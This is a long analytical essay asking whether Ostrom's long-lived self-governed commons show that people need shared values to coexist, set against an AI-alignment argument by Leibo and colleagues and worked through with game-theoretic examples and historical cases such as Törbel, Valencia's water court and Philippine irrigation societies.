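# Do self-governed commons depend on shared values?

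## The claim about commons and the objection to it

A self-governed commons is a shared resource, such as a pasture, a forest or an irrigation canal, whose users make, monitor and enforce most of their own rules. The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom described such commons in *Governing the Commons* (1990). Communities in Switzerland, Japan, Spain and the Philippines had run them for more than a century, and in the oldest case for more than a thousand years, without dividing everything into private plots or handing control to the state. Ostrom shared the 2009 Nobel Memorial Prize in economics for this line of work.

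Some AI researchers now cite Ostrom to argue that AI developers need not look for a single set of human values to build in, because people manage to live together without agreeing on values. A natural objection is that the villagers who maintained their canals and pastures did agree on values, since they trusted one another, repaid cooperation with cooperation and cared about fair process. If so, the commons are poor evidence that people can live together without shared values.

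### Why theorists expected ruin

A common-pool resource is hard to keep people out of, and whatever one person takes from it is no longer there for anyone else. Fishing grounds, forests and groundwater are examples. A weather forecast is also hard to withhold, but one farmer's use of it leaves just as much for the next, so it is a public good. Food is a private good because eating it leaves less for others, but a shopkeeper can easily refuse it to people who do not pay. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom (2009) complained that economists had long recognized only private and public goods, and so had no separate category for fisheries and forests.

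Users of a common-pool resource are tempted to take too much and to leave the upkeep to others, since a repaired canal also carries water to farmers who didn't help repair it. *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), by the biologist Garrett Hardin, uses the example of a shared pasture to explain the first temptation. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps the whole gain from it, while all the herdsmen split the damage from overgrazing, so he gains by adding another animal, and then another. Every other herdsman reasons the same way, and Hardin concluded that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all."

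Ostrom set out the same reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does best by acting selfishly, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Two herders share a meadow that can feed a fixed number of animals. If each grazes half that number, each earns 10 units of profit. If both graze as many as they can sell, both earn nothing. If only one holds back, that herder loses 1 and the other earns 11. Whatever the neighbour does, a herder earns more by grazing more (11 beats 10, and 0 beats a loss of 1), so both overgraze and earn nothing. The economist Mancur Olson had reached a similar result for groups in general: people have little reason to help produce a benefit they will enjoy whether or not they help.

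Some policy writers concluded from this that only a central authority could save a commons, and others that only private ownership could. Ostrom thought both sides were too sure of themselves, and showed that the case for central authority depends on how accurately the authority identifies overgrazers. Suppose an agency fines overgrazers 2 units. If it never makes a mistake, restraint becomes the better choice, because overgrazing beside a restrained neighbour now earns 9 instead of 11. But if it judges correctly only 70 percent of the time, letting some offenders off and fining some innocent herders, overgrazing is again the better choice. Each herder then ends up with an expected loss of 1.4 units, which is worse than having no agency. The agency has to be right more than three-quarters of the time for restraint to be the better choice.

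Her deeper objection was that herders, unlike the suspects held in separate cells in the prisoner's dilemma, can usually talk to each other and change the rules they face. In another version of the game, she let them negotiate a contract, split the cost of an enforcer and refuse any terms they disliked. They agree to share the meadow as long as enforcement costs less than the contract gains them, and if the talks fail, they are no worse off than before. Herders also know the meadow and one another's habits better than a distant official does.

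In a later entry for the economics reference site Econlib, Hardin restricted his prediction to an "unmanaged commons" and acknowledged that limits on each herdsman's animals had protected some old English pastures. Who could manage a commons remained in dispute.

### The eight design principles

Ostrom first hoped to find particular rules that led to success, but the rules varied too much from place to place. She recalled that she eventually gave up and looked for broader regularities that long-lived systems shared and failed ones lacked. She called these design principles, though the users need not have had them in mind. Three of them are procedural, meaning that they concern how a group makes decisions, settles disputes and deals with offenders rather than what the result should be.

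1. Clear boundaries. People know who may use the resource and where it ends. Otherwise outsiders can carry off whatever the members' restraint has saved.
2. Rules that fit the place. Limits on when, where and how much people take suit local conditions, and match what users owe in labour, materials or money.
3. Users help make the rules (procedural). Most of the people whom the everyday rules affect can take part in changing them.
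4. Monitoring. Those who check on the resource and its users are users themselves, or answer to them. Where farmers take water in turns, the next in line is standing at the canal anyway.
5. Graduated penalties (procedural). A first offence usually brings a small penalty. Serious or repeated offences bring heavier ones, up to banishment.
6. Cheap dispute settlement (procedural). Users and officials can take a quarrel to a local forum quickly and at little cost. Even a rule that each irrigator must send one person for one day's canal cleaning invites argument about whether a child counts.
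7. Recognition from outside. The government does not challenge the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Nested layers. In larger systems users organise at several levels, with one body for a side canal, say, and another for the main works.

Principle 2 has some claim to the procedural label too, since its later wording asks that people bear costs in proportion to their benefits.

Theorists had expected nobody to bother with monitoring and punishment, because both take time and use up goodwill while everyone shares the benefit. Ostrom answered that well-made rules reduce this burden and that monitors gain something for themselves. A farmer who is willing to obey as long as most others do needs to know whether they are obeying, and can find out by watching the canal. A light fine then reminds the offender of the rule and reassures everyone else that they are not the only ones keeping it.

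In 1990 Ostrom called her list of principles speculative and declined to say that a lasting commons must have all of them. She had also picked her cases because they had lasted, so they are better evidence of what lasting commons look like than of why they last. Comparing them with failed commons helps to identify the reasons. By 2009 Ostrom could cite a review of more than 100 studies by other scholars, two-thirds of which found most of the principles in robust systems and not in failed ones.

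### From the commons to AI

The AI argument comes from Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome*. Most of them work at Google DeepMind but do not write on its behalf. They argue against an assumption that they find, often unstated, in work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend or value. This assumption, which they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, is that rational people with enough time, information and reasoning ability, and free of bias and coercion, would all arrive at the same correct beliefs, values or plans. They see it at work in "coherent extrapolated volition", Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that AI should act on what humanity would wish if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together. Some people in the field would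 not accept this description of their work, because they hold that values can be anything at all and that nobody should expect them to converge.

Leibo and colleagues compare the axiom to Euclid's parallel postulate, which a geometer may adopt or drop and still have a consistent geometry. They drop the axiom, arguing that deep disagreements persist even among people with more education and more time to think, and that trying to settle on one vision of the good risks becoming coercive. They would rather treat disagreement as permanent and ask how people live with it.

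Leibo and colleagues answer that coexistence rests on conventions, norms and institutions, such as traffic laws, courts, parliaments and village land tenure. They compare society to a patchwork quilt, with these as the stitches. What holds people together despite profound disagreement, they write, "is not value convergence, but practical mechanisms for coexistence". They cite three works for this claim, including *Governing the Commons*, and their proposals for AI design start from it. *Positive Alignment* (2026) also pairs their argument with Ostrom's work, citing them together with a later article of hers in support of "designing for disagreement".

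Leibo and colleagues also cite Ostrom's book for a different purpose, to support the point that members of a single community understand its rules and the penalties for breaking them, and that shared local understandings hold each patch together. That puts Ostrom's villages inside one patch of the quilt. The same village can also show how people who disagree deeply stay together, but only if its members did disagree deeply, and Leibo and colleagues describe no commons in enough detail to show that they did.

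They do explain how an institution might work without agreement behind it. People may accept a judge's ruling against them because they regard the process as legitimate. They may obey a law they dislike because the state enforces it, as when the US government enforced school desegregation. Powerful groups may support a system because it benefits them, and others may go along out of habit. On this account, a society can function even if many of its members only act as if they agree.

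Leibo and colleagues concede that the frameworks that let people with different outlooks coexist often rely on widely held procedural norms, or on shared condemnation of extreme acts such as war crimes. They add that these norms are products of history rather than timeless universal values, and that people defend them for practical reasons within systems like liberal democracy. But that point is about where the norms come from, and people can still care about a norm for its own sake even if it is local, recent and man-made.

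### The objection in four steps

An early relative of the objection appeared soon after Ostrom's book. Singleton and Taylor (1992), in *Common Property, Collective Action and Community*, went back over her cases and argued that users can solve their problems entirely by themselves to the degree that they form "a community of mutually vulnerable actors". They thought the book had obscured how central community was. Mutual vulnerability is not yet agreement on values, since people who can hurt one another may cooperate out of plain prudence. The objection to Leibo and colleagues goes further:

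1. Enduring commons need shared norms of trust, reciprocity and fair process.
2. Those norms are values.
3. So enduring commons show agreement on values.
4. So they are not evidence that people can coexist without agreeing on values.

None of the eight design principles mentions trust or reciprocity, but the book offers a good deal of support for step 1 elsewhere. Ostrom reported extensive norms of proper behaviour in all her long-lived cases, among users who differed little in wealth, skills or ethnicity, and she argued that norms against cheating reduce the resources needed for policing. Yet she also held that reputation and shared norms were not enough, because people who could rely on them would not have put so much into monitoring and penalties. "Need" is also a strong word, since the norms might be indispensable, merely helpful, or a by-product of neighbours dealing with each other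 for centuries. In *Community and the Endogenous Solution of Commons Problems*, her reply to Singleton and Taylor, Ostrom (1992) asked separately whether community is important, sufficient or necessary, and the same questions have to be asked of trust, reciprocity and fair process.

Calling these norms values raises the question of why people keep following them. A value is roughly something a person cares about for its own sake and would give something up for even when nobody is looking. Ostrom partly supports the objector. She defined norms of behaviour as valuations that people place on actions in themselves, apart from their immediate consequences, and wrote of the shame and guilt of breaking a promise. But she also noted that other people's censure reinforces a shared norm. A farmer who closes the sluice on time may care about fairness, or may want to avoid censure from a neighbour who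 is waiting.

Step 3 moves from a claim about the norm to a claim about the people who follow it. Even if some of the villagers value fair process, others may follow it out of habit or self-interest, and those who value it may do so for different reasons. People also mean different things by "fair". Leibo and colleagues list equal shares, shares according to need, reward for effort and respect for rank as rival conceptions. So people who agree on a rule may not agree on the values behind it.

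The phrase "without agreeing on values" in step 4 is ambiguous. If it means without agreeing on any value, step 4 follows from step 3, because a single shared value is enough to rule out the example. If it means without agreeing on all values, step 4 does not follow. A village's farmers might all care about taking fair turns at the water but quarrel about God, marriage and the king, and they would still be living together without agreeing on everything. If the phrase means without agreeing on the deepest values, whether step 4 follows depends on whether taking fair turns is one of them, and the farmers might disagree about that.

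Leibo and colleagues can be quoted on either side. They reject an axiom about a single ethics and deny convergence on "shared foundational values", which leaves room for agreement on less fundamental matters. Their concession about procedural norms fits that reading. Elsewhere they write, without such a qualifier, that social stability need not depend on shared values, and the objection applies more clearly to that claim. The question for step 4 is which values people must share to live together, and how much they can continue to dispute.

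Even if the objection succeeded, it would not support the Axiom of Rational Convergence, which is about where ideal reasoning would lead everyone. Villagers may share norms because they grew up with them, and the people in the next valley may have grown up with others.

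## When a shared norm counts as a value

Ostrom's work supports step 2, the claim that norms of trust, reciprocity and fair process are values, because she defined norms as valuations of actions in themselves. In *Governing the Commons*, she treated norms as internal factors in a person's choices, along with the gains and losses he expects and the weight he gives to the future. When people hold a norm strongly, she wrote, they often don't consider a forbidden act. If a very large gain brings it to mind, they still see a large drawback to it. Most people would say that someone who thinks like this has a value.

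But her wording leaves some room for doubt. She distinguished these valuations from an action's "immediate" consequences, so they could still reflect its long-term ones, as when a farmer respects his neighbour's turn because he is thinking about the next twenty years. She also expected every group to contain people who ignore its norms when they get the chance, so a village can share a norm that some villagers do not hold. In later work she separated a norm from the feelings and pressures that make people follow it, which makes step 2 look weaker.

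### Strategies, norms and rules

Crawford and Ostrom, in *A Grammar of Institutions* (1995), proposed a common format for describing how a group behaves, and Ostrom (2005), in *Understanding Institutional Diversity*, published a revised version. A full statement has five parts: whom it applies to, whether they must, must not or may do something, what that something is, when and where it applies, and what happens to people who disobey. Dropping parts gives three kinds of statement, which might run like this on an irrigation canal:

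- Shared strategy: farmers open their gates on their own day.
- Norm: farmers must open their gates only on their own day.
- Rule: farmers must open their gates only on their own day, or else pay a fine.

People follow a shared strategy because it is in their interest, given what others do. In Crawford and Ostrom's example, whoever placed a phone call rings back if the line drops, though nobody has a duty to. A notice telling people to clean up their own mess in a shared microwave states a norm, since it contains a "must" but no penalty. Adding "or else" would make it a rule only if the group had decided on the penalty, another norm or rule allowed or obliged somebody to impose it, and somebody had the job of watching for violations.

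To represent the "must" in a game, Crawford and Ostrom add a norm payoff, which they call delta, to whatever the players earn in money or water:

delta = delta-obey + delta-break

delta-obey = delta-obey (external) + delta-obey (internal)

delta-break = delta-break (external) + delta-break (internal)

Pride is the internal reward for keeping a norm, and guilt is the internal penalty for breaking it. The external reward and penalty are other people's esteem and blame. Pride and guilt add up because each makes keeping the norm more attractive than breaking it by a further amount. A farmer who would feel pride worth 1 unit of grain for keeping his turn, and guilt worth 1.5 units for cheating, has 2.5 units more reason to keep it.

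At least one of the four parts must be nonzero for a norm to affect the game, but it need not be an internal part. In a village where people fear gossip and feel no guilt, "farmers must keep their turns" is still fully a norm. So norms are not values by definition, and step 2 needs evidence about what the people who follow them think and feel. The objector can reply that gossip hurts only because the gossips care about fairness, so one person's prudence depends on other people's values. That may be true of some villages, but a neighbour may also complain simply because a cheat took his water.

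In *The grammar of institutions*, Schlüter and Theesfeld (2010) said it was necessary to separate formal penalties from what they described as moral and emotional factors, but then re-examined how much weight the grammar puts on delta. Their description fits guilt and pride better than reputation, which even a person with no moral feelings may want to protect.

### Two farmers on one canal

Suppose two farmers take water from the same canal on alternate days. If both keep to their turns, each earns 3 units of grain. If both cheat, each earns 1. If only one cheats, he earns 5 and the other earns nothing. This has the same structure as the herders' dilemma, since each farmer earns more by cheating whether the other keeps to his turns (5 rather than 3) or cheats (1 rather than 0).

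Guilt changes these payoffs, and its timing matters. In the table, guilt is 3 units, meaning the farmer would give up 3 units of grain to avoid it.

| The farmer's choice | Neighbour keeps his turns | Neighbour cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Keep turns | 3 | 0 |
| Cheat, with no guilt | 5 | 1 |
| Cheat, with guilt in every case | 2 | −2 |
| Cheat, with guilt only towards a neighbour who keeps his turns | 2 | 1 |

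A principled farmer feels guilty about taking water out of turn whatever his neighbour does. Cheating would gain him 2 units of grain if the neighbour keeps his turns and 1 unit if the neighbour cheats. If his guilt outweighs 2 units, he keeps his turns without having to know anything about the neighbour. Crawford and Ostrom state the general condition as internal norm payoffs larger than the gain from being the only cheat. That is enough on this canal because cheating gains him more when the neighbour doesn't cheat. In a game where cheating gained more against another cheat, guilt would have to outweigh that larger gain.

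A farmer who loses only half a unit to guilt cares a little about fairness, but he still cheats because he ends up with 4.5 units instead of 3. Ostrom made the same point with a game in which one household lays out goods for exchange and another can snatch them. A norm against snatching makes no difference unless the second household would lose more by breaking it than the five units it could gain. Whether people act in line with a value therefore doesn't show whether they hold it.

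A reciprocator feels guilt worth 3 units, but only when he cheats a neighbour who is keeping his own turns. He therefore does best to match his neighbour, keeping his turns if the neighbour does (3 units against 2) and cheating if the neighbour cheats (1 against 0). If both farmers are reciprocators, it is stable for both to keep their turns and also for both to cheat, because in either case neither farmer can do better by changing his own behaviour alone.

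Which of these they reach depends on how much they trust each other. If a reciprocator thinks the neighbour will keep his turns with probability p, he expects 3p from keeping his own and 2p + (1 − p) from cheating, so he keeps them when p is more than one half. Stronger guilt lowers the trust he needs. The threshold would fall to one quarter if guilt were worth 5 units, but if it were barely above 2, he would need to be nearly certain that the neighbour would keep his turns.

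Trust in this example is a belief about what the neighbour will do. Of two pairs of farmers with the same values, one can end up with a well-run canal and the other with a ruined one because they expect different things of each other. The objection lists trust as a shared value, alongside reciprocity and fair process, but part of what people call trust is just this kind of expectation. Ostrom allows that some people value trusting others or being trustworthy. That would be a separate norm payoff, and the reciprocators' canal works without a payoff for trusting.

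A calculating farmer feels no guilt, so he cheats a neighbour he will meet only once. But farmers on a canal usually meet again, and two calculating farmers can each plan to keep to their turns until the other cheats, and then cheat for ever. Game theorists call this plan a grim trigger.

Suppose that after every season there is a fixed chance of another one. If that chance is one half, the farmers will have one more season on average. Keeping turns then brings 3 now and 3 later, and cheating brings 5 now and 1 later, so both come to 6. If the chance is any higher, keeping turns is better. At nine in ten, there are nine more seasons on average, and a farmer can expect 30 from keeping his turns and 14 from cheating. This calculation, like Crawford and Ostrom's general version, assumes that he values next year's grain as much as this year's.

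Families who expect their grandchildren to work the same fields are well above one half. The great age of some commons, which makes them impressive examples, therefore also makes them easier to explain without any shared value. But the grim trigger describes these commons poorly. Crawford and Ostrom report little evidence that people share a belief in its wisdom, and under it one misjudged turn would end cooperation for good, whereas graduated penalties start small. Milder threats can also support cooperation between calculating farmers, but the farmers still have to expect each other to follow the same plan, because everyone cheating forever is also a stable outcome.

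### Who watches the watchman

Concern for reputation can keep a farmer honest without guilt if somebody is watching. If blame would lower a guiltless farmer's payoff by 3 units, he keeps his turns as long as the chance of being seen is above two-thirds. Crawford and Ostrom added a watchman to their game, whose payoff falls when he watches and rises only when he catches a cheat. They found that everyone cooperates all the time only when internal norm payoffs, such as guilt, are enough by themselves to outweigh the temptation to cheat. If the farmers were all honest out of fear of blame, the watchman would catch nobody, earn no reward and stop watching, and farmers would again gain by cheating.

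Whether this supports the objector's view that values are needed depends on how the watchman is paid. Crawford and Ostrom find that if he is paid only when he watches, whether or not he catches anyone, the threat of blame can be enough to make cooperation best for everyone. If he is paid even when he sleeps through his shift, cooperation again depends mostly on the farmers' guilt. The next farmer in line needs no wage to keep watch, because he is guarding his own water.

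A fine gives a farmer another reason not to cheat. Suppose he would gain 2 units by cheating, but guilt, blame and a fine he is sure to receive would each take away 0.8. Together they take away 2.4, which outweighs his gain. If any one of them were removed, he would cheat. In such a village, values help sustain cooperation on the canal, but they are not enough by themselves. People can also obey a rule they think is illegitimate, though Crawford and Ostrom expect them to feel little guilt about breaking rules that rulers impose by force. People may even admire those who break such rules.

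### Tests that separate a value from a prudent habit

On an ordinary day, principled farmers, trusting reciprocators and calculating farmers would all open their gates at the right time. A visitor could tell them apart only by changing the situation. The table lists how each type would be expected to respond, and also includes a reputation-minded farmer, who fears blame but feels no guilt.

| Farmer | Known last season | Unobserved chance to cheat | Neighbour stops keeping turns |
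|---|---|---|---|
| Principled | Keeps turns | Keeps turns | Keeps turns |
| Reciprocator | Keeps turns if he trusts the neighbour to | Keeps turns if he trusts the neighbour to | Cheats |
| Reputation-minded | Keeps turns if people will see and blame him | Cheats | Depends on whether people still blame cheats |
| Calculating | Cheats | Cheats | Cheats |

A farmer who has sold his land and will leave after the harvest knows this season is his last. The calculating farmer then has nothing left to protect, and takes 5 instead of 3. If both farmers have known the date from the start, both will cheat in the last season whatever happens, so good behaviour in the season before it earns no reward. The same reasoning applies to each earlier season, back to the first.

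Calculating people may cooperate for most of a game with a known end if they think the other player might be a reciprocator whose goodwill is worth keeping. Bicchieri (2006) notes in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society*, that until somebody defects, a player cannot tell a far-sighted selfish partner from a true cooperator. So the test has to use behavior in the last season. It also has to rule out fear of blame, since a departing farmer may care what people say about him after he leaves.

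A farmer who can cheat unobserved risks neither blame nor retaliation. This test is hard to arrange with only two farmers, because one whose field is dry can guess who took the water. The loss must have another possible explanation, such as a leaking bank, or the canal must have enough farmers to hide the culprit. A farmer who still leaves the gate shut is giving up 2 units of grain for something other than his reputation. This is the most direct of the three tests, because the working definition of a value is based on what a person would give up when nobody is looking.

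The reciprocator and the principled farmer can both pass the test of leaving the gate shut on a dark night. They behave differently when the neighbour stops keeping his turns. The principled farmer still keeps his own and earns nothing, while the reciprocator cheats, as the calculating farmer does. A single test can therefore mislead, because somebody who saw only how the farmers responded to a cheat would group the reciprocator with the calculating farmer, even though only the reciprocator would leave the gate shut on a dark night.

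Habit can confound any of these tests. Bicchieri argues that people often follow norms in response to cues in the situation, without weighing costs and benefits. A calculating farmer who has opened his gate at dawn for thirty years may do so in his last season out of habit. She borrows the philosopher David Lewis's criterion that a habit is under a person's rational control if he would drop it as soon as it stopped serving his desires. A test should therefore give the farmer repeated opportunities to cheat that he notices and has enough to gain from. If he starts cheating after a few unobserved nights, his earlier honesty was probably a habit that served his interests.

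Passing once is also weaker evidence than it seems. Bicchieri points out that people tip at a roadside diner they will never visit again, with no punishment to fear, and then fail to tip abroad. She argues that if guilt about breaking a personal principle explained the tip at the diner, they should be more consistent.

She also suggests a choice that would separate concern for a norm from concern for the neighbour. Someone is told that he must either cheat a cooperating partner or be cheated by that partner, and that they cannot both cooperate. A benevolent person would rather be cheated, provided the loss is not too great. Someone who follows the norm for other reasons has no reason to prefer being cheated, because the mutual cooperation that the norm supports is no longer possible.

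### Conventions, social norms and moral norms

*Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes Lewis's 1969 theory of convention as still arguably the received view in philosophy. In the definition Bicchieri quotes, a regularity is a convention when almost everyone follows it, expects almost everyone else to, and prefers that any one more person follow it, provided almost everyone does. People must also have roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions, and they would have preferred some alternative regularity in the same way if almost everyone had followed that one instead. All of this must be common knowledge, which means roughly that everybody knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

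The order in which farmers take water from a canal can be a convention. If one farmer waters on Mondays and another on Tuesdays, both want to keep to that order, and both would have kept to the reverse order if that had been the custom. Neither needs to think one order is better than the other. A village can agree on many such details without sharing a value.

Keeping to the list when water is short is harder to treat as a convention, because a farmer who cheats while the other keeps his turns gains 2. Bicchieri reserves the term "social norm" for situations like this, in which people's interests conflict but everyone can gain by cooperating. On her definition, a social norm exists in a group when enough people know the rule and prefer to follow it if they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to. Some people also need to believe that others may reward or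 punish them.

A norm of this sort turns the farmers' dilemma into a coordination problem, as the reciprocator's guilt did. Lahno, in *Norms as Equilibria*, describes this part of her theory as a transformation of preferences. Her formula multiplies the loss that a breach causes by k, the player's sensitivity to the norm, and subtracts the result from the player's payoff. If one farmer cheats while his neighbour keeps his turns, the neighbour loses 3 and the cheat's payoff becomes 5 − 3k. When k is above two-thirds, a farmer whose neighbour keeps his turns therefore does better by keeping his own.

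With k at 1, the cheat ends up with 2, as the reciprocator did. But Bicchieri also lowers the victim's payoff, from 0 to −3, because people who are sensitive to a norm dislike being wronged as well as doing wrong. Under this formula, each of the two farmers must be more than 80 percent sure of the other before keeping his turns, whereas the reciprocator needed to be only more than 50 percent sure. Caring about fairness in this way makes a farmer less willing to risk cooperating with his neighbour.

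Bicchieri holds that moral norms require an unconditional commitment, at least in principle. Someone who thinks killing is wrong does not regard other people's killings as a reason to kill. To find out which kind of norm a person holds, she would ask what he would do if his expectations of others changed. A man who normally tells the truth might say it would be stupid to do so in a world of systematic liars. He may not have realized that his honesty was conditional before he was asked.

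By this standard, much of what the objector calls fair process consists of social norms. The philosopher David Hume thought that the obligation to follow the requirements of justice depends on expecting others to follow them, so Bicchieri counts them as social norms. She sees nothing inherently good in fairness norms beyond their role in regulating how a society distributes goods and privileges. The objector may disagree with her about this. On her account, whether a norm is social or moral depends on the attitude of the person who follows it, so the same norm may be social for one villager and moral for another.

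One person can have mixed reasons too. An article in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews on her later book *Norms in the Wild* gives the example of handwashing, which people may do partly for their own reasons and partly to contribute to a public good that they expect others to contribute to.

People can generally obey a norm that very few of them support. Bicchieri describes a community in which most women privately dislike wearing a veil, but each believes that the others think it her religious duty. Because each woman takes the others to be sincere, nobody speaks up. For an example closer to reciprocity, she retells the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their roofs at night so that nobody could offer help and put them in debt. They knew the norm of returning favours and organised their lives around avoiding it, so it would be strange to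 say on that evidence that they valued it.

Bicchieri also observes that, over time, people often come to see a well-established practice as good in itself, like the smoker who at first obeys a ban for fear of a reprimand and later refrains even when he is alone. Farmers might likewise start keeping to their turns out of self-interest and raise children who would be ashamed not to. The members of an old commons may therefore never have needed to value its norms, or they may have had plenty of time to learn to.

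### Whether conditional reciprocity is a value

How much of step 2 holds depends heavily on the reciprocator, who gives up 2 units of grain in the dark when he trusts his neighbour to keep to his turns, but takes the water without guilt once the neighbour cheats.

One can argue that a person who cooperates only when others do still holds a value, and that the condition is part of it. Reciprocity means returning cooperation for cooperation, so a farmer who keeps to his turns while his neighbour robs him is being generous or stubborn, not more reciprocal. Similarly, a buyer who withholds payment because the goods never came may still care about keeping his word. The reciprocator's commitment also meets the working definition of a value, since he makes a real sacrifice that nobody sees to treat a fair neighbour fairly.

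Bicchieri's account, however, suggests that the reciprocator is attached to an arrangement, and only while it lasts. She argues that people conform because they recognise other people's expectations as legitimate, and that guilt is a by-product that presupposes this recognition. A man surrounded by liars who expect the truth from him would probably feel no guilt about lying. After cooperation on the canal breaks down, the reciprocator earns 1 instead of 3 and has only the lost grain to regret. Somebody who cared about fairness for its own sake would presumably mind the unfairness as well.

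Requiring a value to hold in all circumstances would be too strict, however. Bicchieri concedes that people can abandon even commitments they regard as moral, and cites the recollections of concentration camp survivors and SS officers. The principled farmer differs from the reciprocator in how he judges himself when he gives in. He thinks he has done wrong, while the reciprocator thinks his neighbour's conduct excused him.

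A third farmer would help to decide between the two answers, because with only two on the canal, "my neighbour cheats" and "everyone else cheats" describe the same event. Suppose most of a village has stopped taking turns, but one farmer still keeps to his. Some reciprocators would go on respecting that farmer's water because he has treated them fairly. Their cooperation depends on how the other person behaves, but their commitment to repaying fair treatment does not depend on the custom surviving, so it seems right to call that commitment a value. Other reciprocators would take his water too, because the rest of the village no longer follows the custom. Bicchieri similarly writes that some people would drop a norm of reciprocity if those around them consistently violated it, while others have deep moral reasons to uphold it even when they are betrayed.

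Step 2 is therefore true of principled farmers and of reciprocators who would still deal fairly with the last neighbour who did the same. It is false of calculating and reputation-minded farmers, and doubtful for reciprocators who would give up the norm if everyone else did. A record that a village kept to its turns for five hundred years is consistent with any of these types of farmer.

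## What long-lived commons communities agreed on

Ostrom's case records give a good deal of support to step 1 of the objection, that enduring commons need shared norms of trust, reciprocity and fair process. On pages 88 and 89 she wrote that norms in the long-lived mountain villages and irrigation systems she studied "narrowly define" proper behaviour, and she found no sharp divisions among the users. Families had lived side by side for generations and expected their grandchildren to farm the same land.

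One example is Törbel, a Swiss village of about 600 people. In 1483 its residents signed articles forming an association to regulate the high pasture, the forests and the waste land. A rule of 1517 let each citizen send only as many cows to the summer pasture as he could feed through the winter, and villagers were still enforcing it when the anthropologist Robert Netting studied them in the 1970s. They felled timber in teams, stacked it in roughly equal piles and drew lots for the piles, a method everyone involved considered fair. Citizens voted on the village statutes, and the cattle owners met every year to discuss the rules and elect officials.

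Under the same articles, an outsider who bought land in Törbel gained no right to the common pasture. Citizenship passed only through the male line, so a local woman who married an outsider could not pass it to her children. Irrigation societies in the Philippines screened prospective members, and a few made them sign an agreement to the by-laws. Some of the agreement in these communities therefore came from choosing who could belong, which doesn't help people who have to share a resource with neighbours they did not choose.

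Shared norms also make policing cheaper, as Ostrom argued on page 204. Inshore fishers find it harder to police trawler crews, who often live and drink elsewhere and have no reputation to keep up in the fishing village. But a commons may not need such norms, because a group without them may still manage by paying for more policing if the resource is worth enough to them. People can also follow a norm without caring about it. Ostrom wrote on page 89 that prudent, long-term self-interest reinforces the norms of proper behaviour, since a reputation for keeping promises helps villagers in all their other dealings.

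Agreement did not guarantee success either. In Mawelle, a fishing village in southern Sri Lanka, about 300 Sinhalese fishers, most of them from one caste, had worked out an elaborate rotation for launching their half-mile-long beach nets from two places. Paul Alexander spent two years there and never saw a quarrel over whose turn it was, although the village had three murders and seventeen serious assaults in that time. But the fishers could not stop one another from buying more nets. Between 20 and 30 would have been enough for the beach, but they owned 100, and the average net went into the water only seven times in 1971. Some fishers tried to get officials to enforce a legal limit on nets, but others persuaded the officials not to.

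Fishers at two Turkish sites, Bodrum and the Bay of Izmir, agreed on less to begin with. Groups with different boats and different interests crowded into the same water and never settled on rules. That fits the objection, but Ostrom also blamed the large number of fishers and the lack of any easy way to make enforceable agreements.

### Policing in the old commons

The villages that succeeded spent heavily on enforcement. The fullest record comes from Castellón, an irrigated district up the coast from Valencia, whose books of fines survive for 1443 and 1486. Guards there imposed 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486, in a community of about 1,000 households. About 42 percent of the fines, or roughly 200 a year, punished attempts to get extra water. The rest were for harm to others, such as flooding a road.

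Ostrom used these figures on page 75 to estimate how often farmers stole water. Each farmer had about 25 turns at the water in a year, and each turn was a chance to cheat. The whole community had 25,000 such chances, and fewer than one in a hundred led to a recorded theft. The guards must have missed some thefts, but even if they missed three out of four, farmers stole water on only about 3 percent of their chances.

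A fine was usually a few pennies, while stolen water could save a season's crop, so the fines alone cannot explain so much honesty. The farmers may well have cared about taking fair turns, but they were also usually being watched. Farmers brought about a third of the charges themselves, an accuser kept a third of the fine, and about one farmer in three encountered a guard in a given year. With that much observation, we cannot tell from the farmers' honesty whether they acted on principle or feared blame.

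Valencia's farmers also had a court, the clearest example of fair process among these cases. Eighty-four irrigators from two canals met in a monastery in 1435 to approve rules on water rights, maintenance duties and fines. For centuries, farmers on seven of the main canals have taken their disputes to the Tribunal de las Aguas, a water court that meets on Thursdays outside the cathedral. Its judges are the chief officers of the canals. One of them questions the parties in public, without lawyers, and the officer whose canal is in dispute takes no part in the decision. The court rules immediately, according to that canal's regulations.

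Shared values can endanger a commons as well as protect it. Medieval irrigators also shared norms of honour, which Ostrom thought probably made matters worse, because a farmer who believed somebody was threatening his water was ready to fight on the spot.

Most of the Japanese villages that Margaret McKean studied hired detectives, who patrolled the common mountain land every day in pairs on horseback. They could demand cash and sake from anyone they caught harvesting illegally. The village kept the harvest and held the offender's tools and horse until he paid a fine. Detectives expected the most trouble just before the official opening day for each plant, when impatient villagers went in early.

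A former detective in Hirano recalled finding thirty intruders at once, among them the heads of some of the leading households. They had come before the opening day to cut poles for their garden vegetables, because they thought the village headman had set the date too late and they might lose the whole crop if they waited. Their penalty was a donation to the village school instead of the usual sake. The objector can say that everyone accepted the headman's authority to set the date and the detective's authority to enforce it, even when the headman was wrong. But the intruders broke the rule to save their vegetables, so if they valued the procedure for its own sake, they valued it less than the crop.

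Better evidence for the objector comes from the depression of the 1930s, when almost everyone in one of these villages was stealing from the commons and knew that the others were too. Inspectors who saw them kept quiet out of sympathy. McKean reported that the thieves still limited what they took so as not to ruin the forest, although each could have gained by taking more and nobody was punishing them. It's hard to explain their restraint by fear of the inspectors. By contrast, the villagers of Shiwa trusted one another much less during a severe drought. The guards were as tempted as everyone else to break the dikes for water, so all the adult men patrolled together every night until the emergency was over.

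The Philippine irrigation societies called zanjeras had to get their members to do hard and sometimes dangerous work. Nine of them shared a 100-metre dam of bamboo, banana leaves, sand and rock, which the river destroyed at least once a year and sometimes three or four times. In 1980 a working member owed about 39 days of unpaid labour on average and missed a little over two of them, an attendance rate that Ostrom puts at about 94 percent (p. 86).

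Robert Siy, who collected these figures, called the labour voluntary. Ostrom thought that misleading, because members who stayed away could expect a penalty. The only way to avoid the work was to leave the society. In societies founded by tenants, members could use their land only as long as they maintained the canals. By-laws usually allowed a society to expel members who broke the rules and confiscate their land, which many landless families would have been glad to take. Even a farmer who cared only about feeding his family would therefore have turned up for the work.

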